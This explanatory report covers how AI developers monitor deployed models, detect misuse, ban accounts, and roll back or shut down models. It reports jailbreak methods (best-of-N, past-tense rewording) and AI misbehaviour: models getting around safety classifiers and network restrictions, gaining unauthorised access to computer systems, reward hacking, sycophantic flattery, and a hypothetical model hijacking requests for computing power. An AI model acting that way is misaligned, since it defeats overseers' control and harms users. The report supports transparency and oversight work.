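# What AI developers disclose about monitoring deployed models and responding when they go wrong

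## What is there to disclose once an AI model is in use?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company computes in training and then runs on servers to answer requests. Deployment means making the model available for use, whether by the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Once a model is deployed, people can use it for harmful purposes such as fraud or hacking (misuse), or the model can take harmful or unauthorised actions that no user asked for (misbehaviour). Developers look for both through post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing information about the model in use. If they find something serious, they can restrict the model, replace it or switch it off.

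OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors publish a great deal about the tests they run before releasing a model, but much less about what happens after release. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on their openness, ranked disclosure after deployment among the weakest areas across companies (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026). How much a developer could disclose depends first on how much it can see and do, which varies with how the model reaches its users.

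### How models reach users

A developer has the most control when people use its own website or app. Every prompt and answer passes through servers it runs, and it can keep a copy. Anthropic confirms in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since 9 June 2026, that it retains what users of its consumer plans type and receive. The developer can also change almost everything about the service: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), the safety classifiers (automated filters that score inputs or outputs for signs of harm) and the tools the model can use, such as web search. It can suspend an account, restore an earlier version (rollback) or end access for some or all users (withdrawal).

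Businesses mostly connect through an application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets their software send prompts to the model and receive answers. The developer still runs the model and can change it. It sees the text that passes through the API, but often doesn't see the product built around the model or the person using that product. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use for up to 30 days, and these logs may include prompts and answers. Customers with strict confidentiality duties can apply for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no content after processing a request.

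That arrangement limits what monitoring can find, because some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic therefore now requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, with exceptions for eligible organisations.

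A business may also reach the same model through a third company's cloud, where the developer sees even less. Anthropic applies its retention rule wherever it offers these models, but on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Amazon retains the data. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, its own staff may review them, and it does not share them with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page. AWS can also suspend a customer. Even a model's retirement date can differ between the two companies. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS listed it until 10 September. That was a routine retirement, but a developer that announces a withdrawal still has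 to explain which of these routes it covers.

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download the parameters and run them where the developer cannot see what happens. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, explains that the developer cannot trace misuse to its source or retract the model, and that a corrected version helps only if the people running the old one adopt it. Users can also remove the safety training with modest further training. The developer has only indirect evidence, such as modified copies that people post publicly or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. The useful disclosures from such a developer concern decisions before release. Z.AI, for instance, staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, giving vetted security partners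 access first and publishing the full weights last.

In an internal deployment, the developer can in principle record everything its staff and automated agents do with a model, and can stop it at once, but outsiders see nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A full shutdown, in which the developer stops every running copy it controls, therefore has to include internal copies. An announcement about the public product does not show whether those were stopped too.

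### Why testing before release is not enough

Before releasing a model, developers test it on large sets of prompts, score its answers, and pay people to attack it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why failures still appear after release: unpredicted behaviour, hostile users and unforeseen uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's abilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools and software around it, so a list of foreseeable misuses made in advance will inevitably be incomplete. It also finds that most organisations do not draw up such a list systematically.

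A study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this. Researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Attackers also keep finding new attacks after developers train models to resist the known ones. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to defeat safety training, and one crowd-sourced project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

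*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also reports that testing a model on its own gave a misleading picture of how safe it would be as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour. In the categories where a comparison was possible, when the real rate of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time.

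The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by means the developer did not intend). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to the difficulty of reproducing the live environment, especially tools whose results depend on the state of the outside world. Their method repeats the same measurements after release, and without that step readers could not have known that this forecast was so far off.

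Finally, the model that people use may differ from the one the developer tested months earlier. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the weights, changes to the surrounding system (system prompts, classifiers, tools, or the routing that decides which model answers a request), and differences between a company's chatbot and its API. Any of these can alter behaviour while the product's name stays the same. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" on its API through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

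DeepSeek at least recorded those changes, but other changes to deployed models seem to go unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers monitored the probabilities that hosted models gave to possible next words and detected 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. When they asked some of the companies what had happened, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The researchers inferred these changes statistically, and some may have been harmless engineering, but outsiders have no way to tell which.

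### Capacity, procedure and record

A developer can disclose its capacity (what it is able to do), its procedure (how it will decide to do it), or its record (what it did on a particular occasion). Company documents often don't distinguish between them.

Suppose a company offers a coding agent through its own app and a partner's cloud. Its website states, "We can withdraw any hosted model," which discloses a capacity. The company later publishes a procedure: if two customers confirm that the agent has entered a computer system without permission, the security lead on duty may withdraw the model without asking anyone else, and must do so within four hours. The procedure specifies the decision-maker, the standard of evidence and the time limit. In June the company publishes a timeline, which is a record of what happened. The second confirmation came at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the model was gone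 from the app by noon, and it stayed available on the partner's cloud until Thursday. Unlike the earlier statements, this record shows that the company met the four-hour limit on its app but missed it on the partner's cloud.

Each kind of statement has its own weakness. A claim of capacity is easy to make and hard to test until there is an emergency or a rehearsal. A procedure gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but doesn't show whether staff follow it. A record is hard to judge without such a standard. If the invented company had published no time limit, nobody could tell whether three days on the partner's cloud was a failure or normal.

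A contingency plan is a developer's advance plan for what it will do, who will decide and who will be told if a deployed model proves dangerous. A trigger is an observation or event that the developer has said beforehand will lead to a particular action, such as the second confirmation in the example.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what developers publish on severe risks appears in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's standing policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks typically take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will apply stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring. Frameworks therefore mainly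 describe procedures, and their conditions mostly concern what a model can do in tests. There are still few outside checks on whether companies comply, and there is no standard form of external audit.

A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long. Of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published safety results in numbers, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one described in the card. Cards mostly cover events before release. Later events tend to be recorded elsewhere, often in company announcements. For example, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, an announcement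 it refers back to in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

### Who needs to know what

The public needs enough information to decide whether to rely on a product and to see whether the company kept its commitments. Regulators can receive more because they can keep it confidential, and the law determines part of what they receive by defining terms such as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. Other developers benefit most from details of how an attack works, because separately built models can share the same weakness. Outside auditors need the underlying evidence, including logs and exact version numbers, to test the developer's account.

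Business customers are becoming a separate audience for monitoring results. Under the system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, without Anthropic's staff needing to review them. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. If such systems spread, customers will hold part of the record of what went wrong, and a developer's public account of misuse could be incomplete even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything.

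Developers also need information from others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of harm are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so no single organisation sees them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The companies' own attempt to sort out these flows is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May. It separates three activities that people often confuse:

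| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |

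Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a defined event. The Forum rightly warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. An authority can receive a prompt and accurate report about a model that nobody has worked out how to withdraw. None of the three activities requires publication, so a company could do all of them well while the public learned nothing.

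The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Its *Our mission* page states that member firms fund it through fees and that their representatives make up its operating board. Six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have piloted information sharing under a voluntary March 2025 agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that the pilot led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, but does not describe them.

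The Forum's position matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It would generally leave these to voluntary channels, arguing that broad legal duties would overwhelm authorities with trivial reports and make companies wary of sharing early warnings with one another. Those are real drawbacks, but voluntary reporting would also let companies decide which near misses to disclose. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose work Sidhu and colleagues review, want mandatory reporting to include near misses. Mature high-risk industries already collect near-miss reports systematically to find hazards before anyone is hurt, but AI has no comparable system in wide use.

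## What do developers say about how they detect misuse and misbehaviour?

Developers describe detection as a series of layers, with fast automated checks on live traffic and slower, more resource-intensive checks on a small part of it. Sidhu and colleagues set out three automated layers. Safety classifiers screen prompts and answers during use. Flagged conversations then go to classifiers that can use more computing power because no user is waiting for the result. Other monitors periodically search accumulated logs for failures that the live classifiers missed. Human investigators follow up leads from all three layers, and users and outside researchers report problems that the automated checks missed.

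### The layers in practice

Anthropic has published a detailed list of which cybersecurity requests the live classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block and which they should allow. They should always block ransomware, malware development and sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and the writing of exploits, until Anthropic can better limit these abilities to people it knows to be legitimate. Scanning publicly accessible systems is less risky, and the classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction. They should allow debugging, log analysis and the study of existing malware.

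Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests (false negatives) but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but gave no error rates with the list.

When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request falls back to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. At launch, the classifier was so broad that it flagged almost all biology queries. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot work out what share of sessions still involve a fallback. On harmful requests, it wrote only that it had verified that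 the new classifier would "still generally trigger".

One absolute figure appeared when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Users can infer from this how often to expect an interruption, but not how many interruptions were justified. The figure also predates the biology update and a newer cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic says flags benign coding requests more often.

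Developers use slower review because some misuse isn't visible in any single exchange. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. They work out what the person was doing and how, identify who it was if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. They need partners because one developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages.

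Anthropic also takes reports from outside the company. It invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and has drafted a scale for grading their severity. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and proactive detection as the two pillars of its system.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite this as evidence of systematic gaps in automated coverage. But production incidents are failures of a running service, so the figure is not an estimate of how much misuse gets past safety classifiers. Sidhu and colleagues add that where harm is spread thinly, a developer may have no way to learn of it except from the people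 affected.

### What eleven safety frameworks describe

Sidhu and colleagues also surveyed how 11 developers describe their monitoring: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They read each company's public safety and security framework and marked each of eight practices as explicitly present, ambiguous (including high-level commitments without operational detail) or not mentioned. The totals are as follows:

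| Practice | Explicit | Ambiguous | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing outputs to their source | 2 | 0 | 9 |

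About half of the companies describe a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA mention tracing outputs to their source. NVIDIA embeds watermarks in its models' outputs so that scanning tools can recognise the outputs later.

The entries vary a lot in substance. Microsoft requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting and sorting user feedback, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, accepts anonymous incident reports and sells monitoring tools to businesses that build on its platform. xAI describes real-time monitoring with alerts when a measurement crosses a threshold, and classifiers for requests about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google uses automated and manual checks to detect violations of its API policy. If a model's reasoning ability could undermine human control, Google may also add automated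 monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Meta's framework concentrates on risk assessment before release, and Meta is the only one of the 11 companies without an "explicit" mark.

None of these four entries gives the share of traffic covered, an error rate, a detection time or the number of banned accounts. For OpenAI, Sidhu and colleagues found a reference to a monitoring and incident response plan, also without operational details.

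The survey covers only frameworks, so it can miss what companies disclose elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic reports on its website that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The survey dates from July 2026, so some of the frameworks may have changed since. It includes no Chinese developers. A Chinese company that publishes its model weights, as Z.AI does, could describe monitoring only for the copies it hosts itself.

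### Why most flags are false alarms

Error rates matter because serious misuse is rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful conversations a day. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 950 and miss 50. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

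The company could truthfully call this classifier 99.9% accurate because it classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

If a human reviewer needed two minutes for each flag, a single day's flags would take about 3,400 hours, the work of more than 400 people on eight-hour shifts. A slower, more careful classifier can filter the flags first. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the real ones, the reviewers would receive about 1,900 conversations, nearly half of them harmful. But the whole system would miss about 100 harmful conversations a day instead of 50.

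Even the developer would find it hard to measure how many harmful conversations the first classifier missed. Only about 1 in 2 million of the conversations it did not flag is harmful, so a random sample would contain almost none. The developer has to estimate the miss rate in other ways, such as testing the classifier on prompts known to be harmful or paying people to get past it, but these tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of.

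How many false positives a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Sending a biology student's question to a slightly weaker model is only a nuisance, so a developer can accept many false positives to catch more misuse. Automatically banning accounts would be indefensible if 99 out of 100 flags were wrong.

A company that discloses only that it uses classifiers leaves out most of what an outsider needs to judge them: which products and harms they cover, how often they miss harmful use or flag harmless use, and what happens to a flagged conversation and how quickly.

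### Banned accounts

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, as it reported that August, and 1.45 million in the second half, according to its January 2026 update. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

Anthropic does not explain the jump in bans or break them down by cause. The jump may reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. The grounds for a ban may also have widened. In August 2025 the company described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which regions it serves.

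Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The ratio of overturned bans to appeals thus rose from about 3% to about 11%, while the number of appeals per ban hardly changed. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because not everyone who is banned appeals. A spammer with many accounts has little reason to appeal, and a user banned by mistake may move to a competitor instead.

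Anthropic does break down its reports of child sexual abuse material by detection method. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A similar breakdown of the 11.4 million bans would show how many began with a classifier, an investigator or a complaint.

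### Threat reports

Threat reports describe a small number of cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

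In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of its hacking, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, many of them in Ukraine.

In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. That is how long the abuse lasted, but a reader would also need to know when Anthropic first noticed it to work out how long detection took.

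In these cases, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one instance of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). The report can only include misuse that was detected, so how reassuring this is depends on how well the company monitors those models.

Anthropic has also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected these cases too, choosing those with enough detail to study. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the 832 are.

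OpenAI banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it described in a report of 8 October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

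NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Much of the evidence came from these reports. OpenAI investigated the successes the operators claimed and found that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts had. But these operators had described their work where OpenAI could read it, and more careful ones would leave less evidence.

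OpenAI's reports can be very specific about what an operator did but vaguer about scale. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions tasks as minor as removing hyperlinks and formatting data for worksheets. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, reports that OpenAI banned "a cluster" of accounts, which doesn't indicate how many. Case studies like these help other companies recognise the same tactics, but they are a poor basis for judging how much misuse OpenAI or Anthropic fails to find.

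### Watching the model itself

Detecting misbehaviour requires different monitoring from detecting misuse, because the user's request may be harmless. Anthropic monitors how its models behave in internal use. It caught Claude Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to use a service without authorisation. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual responses from the model), and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for the misbehaviour it found in Claude Mythos 5.1.

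This is more informative than a statement that monitoring takes place, but readers need the total to interpret the percentage. If the company monitored 10 million completions, 0.01% would mean up to 1,000 cases. The rate also includes only cases the monitors caught in the part of the traffic they covered.

These findings also depend on how developers define their terms. Anthropic found no "oversight evasion" by Opus 5, although an outsider might well apply that term to getting around a safety classifier. A low rate can still include serious events, such as the three incidents of unauthorised access to real computer systems that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

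### Who can read the conversations

Most of this monitoring requires the company to keep what people type, and sometimes to have staff read it. The material can be very sensitive. In a report on a criminal scam operation, OpenAI described conversations that mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts and the possible criminal liability of people who had been trafficked and forced to work as scammers. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances from these conversations. Removing names gives only partial protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

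By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations the company retains under its 30-day rule for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain circumstances, for example when an automated system flags the content, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, though its *Covered Models* page gives the period as "at least 30 days". The newest models on that page's list are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November 2026. On Amazon's cloud, the reviewers are AWS's own staff, and customers must choose a setting that permits such review before they can use Fable 5, according to AWS.

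According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page, qualifying organisations can control how long OpenAI keeps their data, and can choose zero data retention on its API. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic has since relaxed its retention rule. Eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's new system for storing monitoring data with the customer is ready. The live classifiers still screen their traffic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it finds misuse. But Anthropic introduced retention for these models to catch attacks spread over many requests, and it cannot search the exempt customers' past conversations for such attacks. It has not published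 how many customers are exempt.

Both companies are preparing automated systems that send alerts to the customer. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if the customer ignores an alert, or if the person misusing the model is the one who receives it.

OpenAI can act against a customer based on an alert even when its staff cannot see the conversation that triggered it. If serious misuse is as rare as in the example above, most first-stage flags will be false, and OpenAI will not be able to identify the false ones by reading the conversations. A customer who wants to contest a decision can share the relevant text, but one who is misusing the model has good reason not to.

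## What do developers say about restricting, rolling back or shutting down a model?

Developers can do more than ban an account when monitoring turns up a problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the first full account of the other options. It adapts cybersecurity teams' methods for handling break-ins to AI models that prove dangerous after release.

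### The range of responses

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five groups. The last column adds what a developer would need in order to use each one.

| Response | Examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account or group, or keeping access only for an approved list (an allowlist) | Knowledge of who the users are |
| Limits on volume | Capping prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Counts of requests from each user and application |
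| Limits on features | Filtering outputs, or ending customers' ability to train the model further on their own data | Control of the model and the software around it |
| Limits on uses | Barring high-stakes applications, or cutting off web browsing and other tools | Knowledge of what customers have built |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, cutting power to its servers, deleting it | Control of every place where the model runs |

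A developer can combine these options, for example by capping prompts per hour for most customers but exempting emergency services on an allowlist. The milder options exist partly to make companies more willing to act early, since cutting off every customer is so costly that a company may delay it.

The fifth group includes both withdrawing a model and shutting it down fully. The difference matters most when a model misbehaves on its own, because withdrawing it can leave internal copies running.

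The plan for using these measures has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. One of the paper's hypothetical cases illustrates all four. In preparation, a company sets its API to close automatically to all but a few essential customers if users mark more than 3% of the model's answers as unsatisfactory. Between 1 and 2 a.m. one night, about 15% of the answers are unrelated to the question, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. The automatic restriction takes effect. By 5 a.m. the staff on duty have concluded that someone is replacing customers' requests with others about biology. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader orders an emergency shutdown, as the written plan allows. The team later discovers that the model itself had hijacked the requests to get more computing power for a task. The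 company keeps the model off and will not restore an earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same.

The 3% limit in this story is less sensitive than it looks. People see only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers, because the rest go to software. Even if people mark every irrelevant answer they see, marked answers cannot reach 3% of the total until about 30% of all answers are irrelevant. The ending is also a useful warning, because rollback is the obvious remedy for a faulty model, and here it might have restored the fault.

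The shutdown also depended on someone awake having the authority to order it. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, but they don't recommend a particular division of authority. They would automate responses where people would be too slow, such as blocking an answer that explains how to make a new pathogen. They would also let staff act when no preset limit has been crossed.

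Developers distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. Disabling an account may contain a case of misuse within minutes, while retraining the model to stop giving such help, and testing the result, can take much longer. If a model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, developers set a very high bar for putting it back into use and want outside auditors to help test it first.

Much of the preparation concerns customers. A company that relies on a model for something critical should agree on a fallback with the developer in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. The contract should allow the developer to restrict the model and exempt such restrictions from any guarantee of continuous service, so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

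It is hard to tell how far companies have built on this scheme. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers detection, triage, investigation, mitigation and a possible review afterwards, in much the same order. But the influences OpenAI names are two sets of risk-management standards and the "responsible scaling policies" first proposed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) has also published a sample safety framework with a section on readiness for serious incidents.

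### What companies say they have in place

Safety frameworks deal mainly with models that are not yet in use. METR (2025) finds that they commonly include a commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready.

Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Its commitment is weaker for a model already in use. If OpenAI has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, it will reassess them and update its report on the model as appropriate. It also has teams that will act to contain incidents "if necessary", but it does not say what would make it withdraw the model.

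Developers' commitments cover both existing procedures and ones they intend to write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, commits the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". This wording doesn't make clear whether any procedure existed yet, and without a deadline nobody could show that Anthropic had broken the promise. A year later OpenAI wrote that it "maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan", though its framework summarises the plan instead of reproducing it.

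Anthropic has since described its arrangements as already in place. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet California's SB 53, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its voluntary policy has become more flexible. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a roadmap of safety plans that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the roadmap remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Version 3.0 also provided for a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models and the company's decisions about whether to continue deploying them. These reports give Anthropic a regular occasion to reconsider a model, but they don't help in an emergency.

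OpenAI's framework does not name anyone who can order a model's withdrawal, though it lists seven offices or groups that may propose changes to the framework, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. It refers readers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment.

OpenAI gave more detail in answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. It said it has formal response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety incidents. The plans include escalation thresholds (the points at which staff must pass a problem up the organisation), response leads and on-call rotations across teams. OpenAI also claimed that it could quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use. It did not say what the thresholds are, how much time is allowed for each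 step or who makes the final decision.

Z.AI made more specific claims in the same survey. It reported a tested ability to restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, and a 24/7 duty roster. It also said it had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous 12 months and tested a full rollback that included internal deployments. The Institute published no date or result for the drill. These are the company's own claims, but an auditor could check each of them, unlike the word "rapidly". OpenAI cited a real rollback as evidence and did not mention drills. In the same part of its index, the Institute gives no comparable answer from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

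Developers say the least about customers who depend on a model. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention fallbacks for them or the order in which the company would warn them. The two best-documented cases give a better idea of what happens in practice.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The rollback that OpenAI cited in the survey was of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

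OpenAI's staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback and promised fixes. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer one on 2 May, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a service outage.

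In that second account, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it admitted was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates, as it had not done with this one.

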